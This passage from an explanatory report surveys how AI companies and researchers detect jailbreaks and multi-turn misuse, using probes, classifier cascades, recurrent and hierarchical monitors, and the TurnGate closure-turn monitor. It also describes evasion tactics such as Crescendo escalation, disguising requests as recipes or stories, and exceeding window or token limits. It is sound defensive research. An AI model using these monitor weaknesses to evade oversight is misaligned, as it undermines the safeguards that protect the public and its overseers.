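The best results came from combining the probe with a text classifier, because the two made different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how detectors ranked the same attacks by suspiciousness. Two text classifiers agreed more with each other than with the probe, at least for the pair the researchers examined most closely, the probe and the Haiku classifier. A plausible reason is that a model answering a question in code words has to represent what the words mean, and the probe has access to that representation, while a separate classifier has to infer the meaning from the text. The measurements don't confirm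 this explanation.

In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a text classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the text classifier's. If the probe gives 3 and the text classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2, so a strong warning from the probe can outweigh a text classifier score that leans slightly towards safe.

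### How much the second generation improved

The table gives the results that Cunningham and colleagues report for the four systems. Costs are relative to the rebuilt first generation.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
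| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's advertised 40-fold cost reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive system in the table. Relative to the rebuilt first generation, the reduction is about 28-fold. Anthropic says the new system adds roughly 1% to the cost of Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers. However, the 23.7% figure was for a Sonnet model. Sonnet is cheaper to run than Opus, so the same classifier would add a larger percentage to Sonnet's cost.

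The size of the drop in the refusal rate also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it reported in 2025, but the drop is only about a third when measured against the rebuilt first generation, which refused 0.073% of queries. The cascade without a probe refused even fewer. The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored live traffic without acting on the scores. Anthropic's announcement applies the figure to harmless queries, but the paper counts all queries, so some of the flags may have been correct.

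Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get the final system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $35,000, and Anthropic gave them sample questions with the grading criteria. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. No method got answers to all eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

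One discovery is too few to show that the probe made the final system safer. At the first generation's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The case for reading whole exchanges is stronger. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the three systems that did so, compared with about 19 expected at the first generation's rate. This comparison is still rough because Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions between rounds of testing.

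### Google's probes and very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, the length of prompts. Google DeepMind wanted probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Training on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the team looked for probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

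The simplest probe averages its token scores over the whole prompt. Suppose a malicious request contains 50 tokens that each score 10, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5, a clear warning. If the same request sits in a codebase of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1. An attention probe should do better because it learns to give more weight to the tokens that matter, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of other tokens can still add up to more than the few large ones.

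One alternative, MultiMax, takes the highest-scoring token under each of several scoring rules, so surrounding text can't dilute the signal. But the longer the prompt, the more likely it is that some harmless token will score highly. For further tests, the researchers selected a design that calculates a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. This makes a single odd token less likely to trigger a flag, while a short malicious request still stands out.

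| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Google's researchers also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The two designs they kept for testing both resembled MultiMax.

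The Gemini cascade has two thresholds. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is at or below the lower one and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. A language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides on prompts that score in between. In Anthropic's cascade, every exchange that the probe scores as suspicious gets a second check. Google's version saves money by skipping that check when the score is at or beyond either threshold, but nothing corrects the probe's mistakes on those prompts.

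The researchers chose the thresholds by testing different pairs on a separate set of prompts and looking for the lowest error at each level of cost. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. Passing about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade could have a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap for most settings, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

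Long conversations were harder to classify than long prompts. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that escalated over several turns and flagged 11% of harmless conversations about security. Flash missed fewer attacks, 14%, but flagged 20% of the harmless conversations. An older type of probe, based on a moving average, missed only 5% of the attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless conversations. Long conversations may have been harder partly because only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks.

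The selected probe also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories. Disguised prompts can therefore fool a probe, even if attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output, as Anthropic argues. The two companies' results aren't directly comparable, because Google's probes read only the user's input at one layer of the model, while Anthropic's read both the input and the answer at all layers.

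### What the companies had deployed by autumn 2026

Kramár and colleagues report that Google has deployed probes that detect cyberattacks in Gemini. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 system cards describe a cascade of two classifiers. A fast one checks whether a conversation concerns a topic such as biology, and if it does, a second one that uses more compute looks for harm. This should make an innocent pretext less useful to an attacker, since a biology question gets the second check whatever its stated purpose. However, the second classifier also has to run on many harmless questions, such as homework.

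Anthropic now varies its safeguards by model as well as by subject. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model, but Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, says it has Fable's expanded biological safeguards. In cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false positives. The smaller Sonnet 5.5 has the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, reports that Opus 5's cyber safeguards also use a probe on all traffic, followed by a language-model classifier.

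In the newest release, from November, an older model answers the requests that Fable 5.2 blocks: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). If Fable 5.2 blocks a harmless request, the user therefore still gets an answer, though one of somewhat lower quality. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. A less sensitive classifier would also block fewer requests, but Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before.

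Refusals can still be a nuisance for specialists when the average refusal rate is very low. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reports that safety classifiers triggered on 42% of the FrontierBench benchmark before that model's release and on 5% with the new model. Even the lower rate is 100 times the 0.05% in Anthropic's shadow deployment, although that earlier system covered different subjects. Sharma and colleagues also found that false positives were more noticeable among chemistry questions than in general traffic. Most people never ask about toxins or software exploits, and their conversations bring the average down.

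### Subjects and sequences that remain uncovered

None of these classifiers would help the safe maker, because classifiers trained on rules about weapons aren't trained to stop instructions for opening a safe, even if they can decode the cake recipe. The safe maker would need its own rules and training examples, or a guard model that can apply a written policy. The same limit applies to most of the misuse in the previous section, including fraud, propaganda and surveillance. In multi-turn tests for its system card, Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance.

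An exchange classifier can only assess the conversation it receives, even on a subject that the rules cover. The Iranian user's login forms and the 2025 spying group's network scans were ordinary work within any one session. Lowering the threshold would flag many honest web developers and security testers without distinguishing them from people working on parts of an attack.

Stolen accounts pose a related problem. Anthropic has found misuse that relied on business customers' stolen credentials, and says such misuse is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A request to scan a company's network may be routine from its security team but alarming from the payroll department's account, even if the two exchanges are word-for-word identical.

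## How can a monitor follow a conversation as it grows?

An exchange classifier checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it, so it must process more text each turn. Anthropic's probe needs little extra computation because it reuses calculations the protected model already makes, but a company monitoring someone else's model usually can't access them. Its monitor can reread the whole conversation each turn, read only the latest part, or keep a compact record and update it as messages arrive.

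### Rereading everything or losing the beginning

Most language models compare every token in a text with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* calculates this number for a conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each. The full conversation has 6,144 tokens, so each layer of the model compares 37.7 million pairs. A monitor that reread the conversation so far after every message would compare about 321 million pairs per layer in total, more than eight times as many as if it read only the finished conversation. Storing earlier calculations can avoid some of this repetition, but it takes up memory.

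Reading only a short window of recent turns takes less computation, but the monitor misses everything earlier. With a window of two turns, the safe maker's monitor would still have the question about the component and the cake recipe, but not the user's claim to have joined the service team or the opening questions about flat batteries and lost codes. A user who guesses the size of the window can also spread the requests further apart.

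A longer window helps some detectors but makes others worse. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, gave four language models either the whole conversation or only its last five turns, and none did better with the whole conversation. The F1 score of Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, was 0.51 with five turns and 0.42 with the whole conversation. The researchers think that harmless early turns dilute the signs of an attack. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* compared scoring each user message separately with scoring all of them joined together. Joining them lowered the detector's AUC from 0.81 to 0.74 on Llama 3.1 but raised it from 0.56 to 0.59 on Qwen2.5. The detector in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* also improved when it had the user's earlier messages. Developers therefore need to test how much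 history to give each detector.

### A state that changes with every message

DeepContext keeps its record in a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. When the user sends a message, a small language model converts it into a vector (another list of numbers), giving more weight to words that tend to matter in attacks. The network combines this vector with the old state to calculate a candidate for the new one. It then mixes the old state and the candidate:

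h_t = (1 − z_t) × h_{t−1} + z_t × c_t

Here h_{t−1} is a number in the old state, c_t is the candidate, and z_t is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the message and the old state. If the old number is 0.2 and the candidate is 0.9, a gate of 0.1 gives a new number of 0.27, and a gate of 0.8 gives 0.76. During training, the network learns which messages should change the state a lot and which, such as a thank-you, should barely change it.

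A final classifier receives both the state and the vector for the newest message, so an openly harmful request still stands out after a long harmless conversation. The state is fixed at 2,048 numbers per layer, so the computation needed for each update doesn't grow with the conversation. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that companies could track the state instead of storing and reviewing long logs. But a reviewer would still need the messages, because nobody can tell from those numbers what a user asked for. The network encodes the user's messages but not the model's answers, so it has no direct record of whether the model refused.

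The researchers trained DeepContext on 437,058 sequences, about 20% of them malicious, and tested it on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations. They compared it with nine other systems, six of which appear in this table. The other three had F1 scores between 0.51 and 0.62.

| Monitor | F1 | Recall | Precision | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.84 | 83% | 86% | 19 ms |
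| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.67 | 60% | 76% | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.67 | 57% | 83% | 125 ms |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.65 | 55% | 81% | 317 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.51 | 42% | 65% | 43 ms |
| AWS Prompt Attack Guardrails | 0.38 | 40% | 36% | 235 ms |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.19 | 11% | 62% | 77 ms |

DeepContext's recall and precision imply about 28 false flags among the 800 harmless conversations, a rate of 3.5%. At that rate, if one conversation in a thousand were an attack, about 98% of DeepContext's flags would be false. It might still serve as the first stage of a cascade.

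The speeds in the table are hard to compare because the times for GPT-5 nano and the cloud services include network delays, and the paper's discussion gives Granite Guardian's time as 1,430 ms instead of 125 ms. DeepContext is fast enough for live chat in any case. It also took 19 ms on a cheaper graphics chip, but 474 ms on an ordinary processor.

### Summarising messages before comparing them

The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers*, from the security company Zscaler, has two levels. First, a language model with 278 million parameters encodes each message separately, producing one vector that summarises the message and another for each of its tokens. A smaller network then compares the summaries, using the order of the messages and whether the user or the assistant wrote them. This comparison can reveal a gradual escalation or a return to a request that the assistant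 refused earlier. The smaller network can also use the token vectors, in case a summary has lost an important word.

The method saves computation by never directly comparing tokens from different messages. For 24 messages of 256 tokens, the first level compares about 1.6 million pairs per layer. The second level compares 25 summaries, including one for the whole conversation, with each other and with all the tokens, which adds about 154,000 pairs per layer. The total is less than a twentieth of the 37.7 million pairs in the joined text. The saving in total computation would be smaller, because other parts of the calculation grow only in proportion to the text's length. Zscaler reports no processing times.

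Zscaler tested the detector on 8,182 safe conversations and 5,856 jailbreaks. Its F1 score was 93.94%, compared with 86.91% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other systems. The detector missed 7.9% of the attacks and falsely flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations, while Claude missed 21.7% and falsely flagged 5.8%. However, Claude was an off-the-shelf model, whereas Zscaler had trained its detector on 98,626 conversations, including many of the same kinds of attack as in the test set and safe chats from the same four main collections. Zscaler removed near-duplicates between the training and test sets, but the detector still had the advantage of having trained on similar material.

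A simpler version of the detector, which averaged the message summaries and so ignored their order, still reached an AUC of 0.960, compared with 0.987 for the full version. Much of the difference between attacks and safe conversations in this benchmark must therefore lie in the messages themselves, such as their subject or wording. Comparing messages mattered more at the chosen threshold, where it raised recall from 76% to 92% and reduced false positives from 4.6% to 2.8%.

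The detector has gaps that a user could exploit. It keeps only the latest 24 messages, or about twelve turns, and 256 tokens of each. Someone who scattered a forbidden question through a long program, as in the reconstruction attacks on Anthropic's classifiers, could put most of the question beyond the token limit. The detector also leaves out the assistant's final answer, so it couldn't check the cake recipe. Although the design could score a conversation after every message, Zscaler reports results only for whole conversations.

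### A conversation as a path

In *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to detect attacks from the path a conversation takes. They reasoned that if an attacker has to steer the model towards a forbidden subject, the steering might leave a recognisable shape before any message looks dangerous. They turned each message into an embedding, a vector that places messages with similar wording or meaning close together, so that a conversation becomes a path from point to point. They then measured features such as the path's length, how directly it led from start to finish, and when sudden jumps occurred.

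Researchers generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four language models. One of the four also served as the attacker, and another judged the results. About 70% of the attacks succeeded. Simple classifiers using the shape of each conversation's path distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.99.

Nearly all of this came from the length of the conversations. An attack stopped when it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran to the eight-turn limit, so a program that only counted turns would have done very well. Removing the turn count from the classifiers' data didn't solve the problem, because every extra message also lengthens the path, and the classifiers used that length instead.

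Ozmen and Majumdar then compared only the first six turns of the 2,926 conversations that lasted at least six, and the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They estimate that length accounted for 95.1% of the original separation, using a model in which the signals from length and shape are independent and normally distributed. In that model, AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d measures how far apart the two groups are. An AUC of 0.991 corresponds to a d of about 3.35, and 0.70 to about 0.74. Because the squares of d add for independent signals, shape contributes 0.74² out of 3.35², or just under 5%. The exact percentage depends on the model's assumptions, unlike the measured fall in AUC.

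The remaining signal appeared early. The AUC was 0.65 with the first four turns and 0.61 with only the first two. Llama Guard 4 was close to chance on the same openings, as expected for a classifier that looks for harmful content, since none had appeared yet. These early results used embeddings based on simple word counts. On the full six turns, such embeddings had worked about as well as those from a large neural model, so a monitor could calculate the path with little compute.

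An AUC of 0.61 is a weak basis for action, and the test was narrower than the paper implies when it describes detecting adversarial intent. All the conversations were attacks, so the classifiers learned to predict whether an attack would succeed. Nobody tested whether they could tell an attacker from an honest customer. Requiring six turns also excluded most of the successful attacks, leaving about 640 of more than 5,200, so the early signal comes from attacks that were slow to succeed.

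### Were the attacks just longer, or about different things?

DeepContext could also have benefited from differences in length, since its test attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations had a median of four. When one suspicious turn is enough to flag a conversation, longer conversations have more chances to be flagged. A monitor that flagged 3% of turns at random would catch about 19% of seven-turn attacks and flag about 11% of four-turn harmless conversations. Length can't explain DeepContext's recall of 83%, but it could explain part of the gap between its flag rates for attacks and harmless conversations. Albrethsen and colleagues give no scores for conversations of equal length.

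The harmless conversations and the attacks also differed in subject. The harmless ones came from collections of general chat, instructions and software function calls, while the attacks came from collections of jailbreaks. A network could therefore do well on this test by recognising dangerous subjects, without following how the user's intent developed. Half of the attacks came from automated tools, a third from human testers, and the rest from a mixed collection.

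Zscaler chose its harmless conversations more carefully, adding 278 long ones to stop the detector from treating length as a sign of an attack and including others that resemble attacks in structure. The good result from averaging the summaries also suggests that the detector doesn't depend mainly on the number of messages. Subject and writing style are more plausible shortcuts. Fewer than 5% of the safe conversations came from the two sets devoted to sensitive subjects or security work, so the overall false positive rate is weak evidence of how the detector would treat a security tester. Zscaler generated 3,211 of the 5,856 attacks itself, and another 802 came from a collection that Albrethsen and colleagues class as automated. About half of the safe conversations were also synthetic, which makes it harder for the detector to succeed just by recognising machine-written text, but it could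 still pick up on differences in wording between generators.

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, controlled for both length and subject. For each attack, they had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the same topic with a similar number of turns. Their monitor estimates the risk of each turn from the internal activations of a language model and keeps a running total:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + Λ_t − κ)

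Λ_t is the risk score of the current turn, and κ is the average score of turns in harmless conversations. If κ is −3, three turns scoring −2, −1 and 0 raise the total to 1, then 3, then 6. An odd turn in a harmless conversation raises the total, but ordinary turns tend to bring it back down, so length alone shouldn't make the total keep climbing. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold, or earlier if simulated continuations suggest that the conversation is vulnerable.

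On three benchmarks, this monitor had an AUC of about 0.91 and falsely flagged between 6.6% and 8% of harmless conversations. On the main benchmark, removing the running total increased the share of attacks caught from 89% to 94%, but also increased false positives from 7.9% to 13.8%. The results suggest that a monitor can still distinguish attacks from harmless conversations when the two are matched by length and topic. But because GPT-4o wrote all the harmless conversations and other systems produced the attacks, the monitor might have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style.

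The best evidence about real users comes from *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, which tested a different kind of detector. It calculates how training would adjust the model if the model began its reply with "Sure", and compares that adjustment with the one typical of unsafe prompts. The detector separated human-written attacks from 183 harmless conversations written by Gemini with an AUC of 0.98, but the AUC fell to 0.76 when the comparison was with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. A threshold that flagged 9% of the Gemini conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak attempts, which made them harder to tell from the attacks. The real conversations also matched the attacks in length, while most of the Gemini ones had only two turns, so realism and length both contributed to the drop.

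The same detector did even worse on 149 successful Crescendo attacks. With a window of three user messages, its AUC was 0.31, so it usually rated ordinary conversations as more suspicious than attacks. The detector received only the user's messages, but in a Crescendo attack the harmful text tends to appear in the model's answers. DeepContext could be vulnerable for the same reason, although its training on multi-turn attacks may help.

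The table compares the tests behind these results. All of DeepContext's authors work at Highflame. Highflame and Zscaler both sell security products for AI systems, so they benefit from results that favour conversation-level monitoring over older filters.

| System | Attacks | Harmless conversations | Matched in length | Matched in topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | Half automated | Ordinary chats, instructions and function calls | No | No |
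| Zscaler's hierarchical detector | At least two thirds automated | About half synthetic | Partly | For a small share |
| Conversation paths | All automated | None | Yes, after correction | Attacks shared a pool of goals |
| SafeDream | Automated in the main benchmark | Written by GPT-4o | Roughly | Yes |
| Gradient detector | Human-written, with a separate automated set | Real ChatGPT logs | Yes, for human-written attacks | No |

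Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the benchmarks have the same name. WildGuard, an open guard model, flagged 19.4% of the harmless conversations in Yan and colleagues' version of the SafeMTData benchmark, but 2.2% in the version used in *SpecGuard*. The two papers used different harmless conversations and testing procedures.

### How much the memory itself contributes

SpecGuard allows a cleaner test of memory because its record consists of readable facts and rules. After each turn, the program records which of 15 facts apply, such as whether the user has set a harmful goal or the assistant has given procedural detail. It then checks ten written rules, four about a single turn and six about two turns in a row. A two-turn rule needs only three states: nothing found, first half found, and both halves found. If the next turn doesn't complete the pattern, the rule returns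 to the start unless that turn matches the first half again. Every flag includes the rule, turns and text that triggered it, so a reviewer can check it.

The researchers ran the program on 10,075 dialogues, first with only the single-turn rules and then with all ten rules. The two-turn rules added 381 correct flags and only 20 false ones. Since the dialogues and the extracted facts were the same both times, the improvement must come from connecting the turns. Most of the gain was on the two English benchmarks, where the two-turn rules added 356 correct flags. They added only 25 on the Chinese benchmark, where the single-turn rules already performed well.

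Updating such a record takes little computing time. The whole program averaged 13.8 ms per turn on an ordinary processor running four conversations at a time. Its F1 score was no lower for dialogues of five or more turns than for shorter ones. The program's weak point is the step that turns language into facts. The safe maker's user never stated a harmful goal during the five turns, and if the program didn't recognise one in the questions about batteries and lost codes, its rules would have nothing to connect with the recipe.

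## At which turn should a monitor step in?

A monitor that can end a conversation has to judge the user correctly and step in at the right turn. Suppose the safe maker's monitor had stepped in at the second turn, when the user asked what a technician does for an owner who has lost the code. It would have stopped this user, but also every locked-out owner who only wanted to know what happens on a service visit, because nothing in the first two turns distinguishes this user from an honest customer. If it had stepped in after the fifth turn, it would still have been right about this user, but the user would already have had the recipe.

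Some researchers treat the earliest flag as the best one. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* rates an accurate detector higher the sooner it flags an attack. Pramod and colleagues point out that in DecomposedHarm, an older test of decomposed tasks, a flag on the first request earns full credit. Rewarding early flags makes sense if a flag only leads to closer attention, but if a flag ends the conversation, it favours monitors that cut people off before they have asked for anything dangerous.

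### The turn that completes the harm

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, propose a more exact target, which this section calls the closure turn. It is the first turn whose answer, added to everything the user has already received, would give a capable person enough information to carry out the harmful goal. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads each of the model's candidate answers together with all the earlier turns, then either passes the answer on to the user or replaces it with a refusal. In the basic version, a refusal ends the conversation.

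As a formula, with t for the number of the turn:

t* = the smallest t for which Suff(earlier turns, question t, candidate answer t, goal) = 1

Suff is 1 if the information is sufficient for the goal and 0 otherwise. When no turn qualifies, t* is infinite. This happens in every harmless dialogue and in attacks where the attacker never obtains enough information.

The closure turn depends on the model's answers, so the same questions can be harmless in one conversation and unsafe in another. In the fifth turn of the safe maker's conversation, the user asks for the technician's visit as a cake recipe. If the assistant replies only that the technician checks the proof of purchase and opens the safe, the user learns nothing useful, so there is no closure turn. If the assistant gives every step in the recipe, closure comes at turn five. If it had already described every step at turn three, closure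 would have come then, and a block at turn five would be two turns late. A monitor that reads only the questions can't distinguish these three conversations, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

How much information is enough also depends on who is asking. A locksmith might need one missing detail, while a novice would need the whole procedure. Shen and colleagues accept this and describe their closure turns as estimates. A further difficulty is that TurnGate, when in use, has to infer from the conversation whether the user has a harmful goal.

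TurnGate would also delay answers in many chat services. These services show an answer while the model is still writing it, but TurnGate has to check the complete answer before delivery. Anthropic's exchange classifier avoids this delay by checking the answer in small batches.

### Scoring a decision to stop

Shen and colleagues treat the monitor's task as a stopping problem, in which someone decides at each step whether to stop or continue and can't undo a stop. Each dialogue ends in one of five ways.

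| Dialogue | What the monitor does | Effect on its score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Never blocks | Reward B |
| Harmless | Blocks at any turn | Cost F |
| Harmful | Blocks at the closure turn | Reward H |
| Harmful | Blocks before the closure turn | Cost E × (1 − φ) |
| Harmful | Has not blocked by the closure turn | Cost M |

The monitor should maximise its average score over all dialogues:

J = average of [B + H − F − M − E × (1 − φ)]

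Only one of the five terms is nonzero for any dialogue. The penalties determine how probable harm must be before the monitor should block. Suppose a conversation has reached its last turn, both rewards are 1, and the penalties are 1 for blocking an honest user and 2 for a miss. If the monitor estimates a probability p that this answer completes a harmful task, blocking has an expected score of p − (1 − p), and passing has an expected score of (1 − p) − 2p. Blocking is better when p is above 0.4. If the penalty for a miss is 5, the monitor should block when p is above 0.25. These values are invented, but any provider that installs such a monitor makes this trade-off, explicitly or not.

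The symbol φ is the partial credit, between 0 and 1, for an early block. Shen and colleagues use three rules to calculate it. Suppose closure comes at turn 6 and the monitor blocks at turn 3. The first rule gives credit only for a block at the exact turn of closure, so φ is 0. The second divides the turn of the block by the turn of closure, which gives 3/6, or 0.5. The third squares that fraction, which gives 0.25. For a block at turn 5, the three rules would give 0, 0.83 and 0.69.

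The test penalises a monitor for stopping an attacker too soon because an attacker's opening questions are often ones that honest people ask too, and the monitor would block them as well. But the harmless dialogues in the test already measure these mistaken blocks directly. A provider interested mainly in how much harm the monitor prevents can therefore add the early blocks to those made at exactly the right turn.

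### Sixteen thousand dialogues from 800 prompts

Training TurnGate required dialogues with a known closure turn, so the researchers built the MTID dataset. They started with 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts from the public WildJailbreak dataset, each set split evenly between chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker pursued each harmful goal over several turns with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. After each answer, a judge model assessed whether the user had enough to reach the goal. If so, the dialogue ended and that turn became the label. With 20 dialogues per harmful prompt, this produced 8,000 harmful dialogues.

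Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked the labels by assessing whether the information was sufficient at the marked turn, and the researchers verified that it had been insufficient one turn earlier. The labels still depend largely on the judgement of language models, which may overestimate or underestimate what a person could do with the information.

The 8,000 harmless dialogues came from the 400 harmless prompts, which share the technical vocabulary of the harmful ones. The same program gathered information over several turns, but for a legitimate purpose, such as studying the sociology of cross-border drug trafficking. Without such examples, a monitor could score well by blocking any mention of drugs or hacking. Using one program for both groups also makes them harder to tell apart by writing style than in the SafeDream test.

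The data was split by prompt, with 70% of prompts used for training, 15% for choosing between versions and 15% for the final test. All dialogues from the same prompt went into the same part. The final test has about 1,200 harmless dialogues, but they come from only about 60 harmless prompts. Dialogues from the same prompt are likely to resemble each other, so the results are less certain than they would be with 1,200 unrelated dialogues.

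The monitor is a version of Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and its training had two stages. First, it learned from individual turns labeled "pass" or "block", with more weight on turns that had a larger reward or penalty. Then reinforcement learning on the recorded dialogues made decisions with a high total score more likely. This total includes rewards and penalties from later turns, so blocking at turn two loses the rewards for passing harmless answers at turns three and four.

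After the first stage, TurnGate missed 37.9% of harmful dialogues. The second stage reduced this to 17.7% and hardly changed how TurnGate treated harmless dialogues. However, 13 of the 20 percentage points gained came from blocking before the closure turn, and only seven came from blocking at that turn. The second stage made TurnGate much better at preventing harm, mostly by making it block more readily.

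### How often TurnGate chose the right turn

The table gives the main results. The recorded harmful dialogues end at the closure turn, so a monitor can't block late in this test, and "missed" means that it never blocked.

| Monitor | Harmless dialogues left alone | Blocked at the closure turn | Blocked early | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| TurnGate after its first training stage | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
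| Same base model, trained on labels for whole dialogues | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2 reading only the questions | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B reading only the questions | 89.8% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.2 reading questions and answers | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 86.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

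TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the harmful dialogues at or before the closure turn, but about half of those blocks came too early. Its average credit for harmful dialogues was 0.41 under the strictest rule, 0.60 under the proportional rule and 0.51 under the squared rule. These figures imply that a typical early block came slightly less than halfway to the closure turn.

Llama Guard 3 missed almost all of the harmful dialogues, but it also blocked only 0.2% of the harmless ones. Shen and colleagues used its built-in verdict of safe or unsafe. A lower threshold might have caught more attacks, so a comparison at equal false positive rates would have been fairer. The threshold is less likely to explain the misses of Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team. It missed 78.8% of harmful dialogues even though it blocked 13.7% of harmless ones, not far below TurnGate's 16.6%.

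Monitors that read only the user's questions either blocked too many harmless dialogues or missed too many attacks. With GPT-5.2, such a monitor blocked 35.2% of harmless dialogues. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, it blocked 10.2% of harmless dialogues but missed 83.1% of attacks. A related method, Intention Analysis, has a model describe what the user is trying to do and then classify that description, without using the answer the user is about to receive. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, it blocked almost 98% of harmless dialogues.

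Shen and colleagues attribute these problems to the missing answers. Their results don't isolate that cause, because GPT-5.2 missed 78.7% of attacks when it read both the questions and the answers, compared with 41.2% when it read only the questions. The instructions probably explain the difference. The monitor with the answers had to decide whether the current exchange produced harmful content, while the one without them had to decide whether all the requests together led towards harm. There is still a strong logical case for reading the answer, since the closure turn depends on it. But a monitor gains little from reading the answer unless it considers what that answer adds to the earlier ones.

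The evidence for training on individual turns is stronger. When the same base model was trained only on whether a whole dialogue was harmful, it missed 8.9% of attacks, fewer than TurnGate, but blocked 39.1% of harmless dialogues. Its training labels didn't mark when a harmful dialogue becomes dangerous, so it tended to block a dialogue as soon as it resembled a harmful one.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two dialogues. In the harmful one, the user starts with general questions about securing cryptocurrency payments and by the third turn asks for help with a phishing site. TurnGate blocked the third answer. A monitor given only the questions had already blocked the second, while Qwen3Guard and the GPT-5.2 monitor that was given the answers never blocked. But the third message states its purpose openly, so a good monitor could have caught it without the earlier turns.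 The harmless dialogue on drug trafficking is more persuasive. TurnGate let it finish, while the other three monitors each blocked it at a different turn.

### When the attacker keeps trying

Because recorded dialogues can't show how a real attacker would respond to a block, Shen and colleagues also tested TurnGate against a live automated attacker that could continue after being refused. The attacker succeeded on 26% of its goals with one round of attempts and just under 68% with five. Intention Analysis allowed about 77% after five rounds, and Qwen3Guard gave little more protection than having no monitor.

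If every round had an independent 26% chance of success, the attacker would reach about 78% of its goals in five rounds. The measured figure is somewhat lower, which suggests that some goals stayed difficult even after repeated attempts. Even so, TurnGate mostly delayed this attacker. In the test, a block only ended the current attempt, but a provider that counted blocks against an account could suspend it after the first few.

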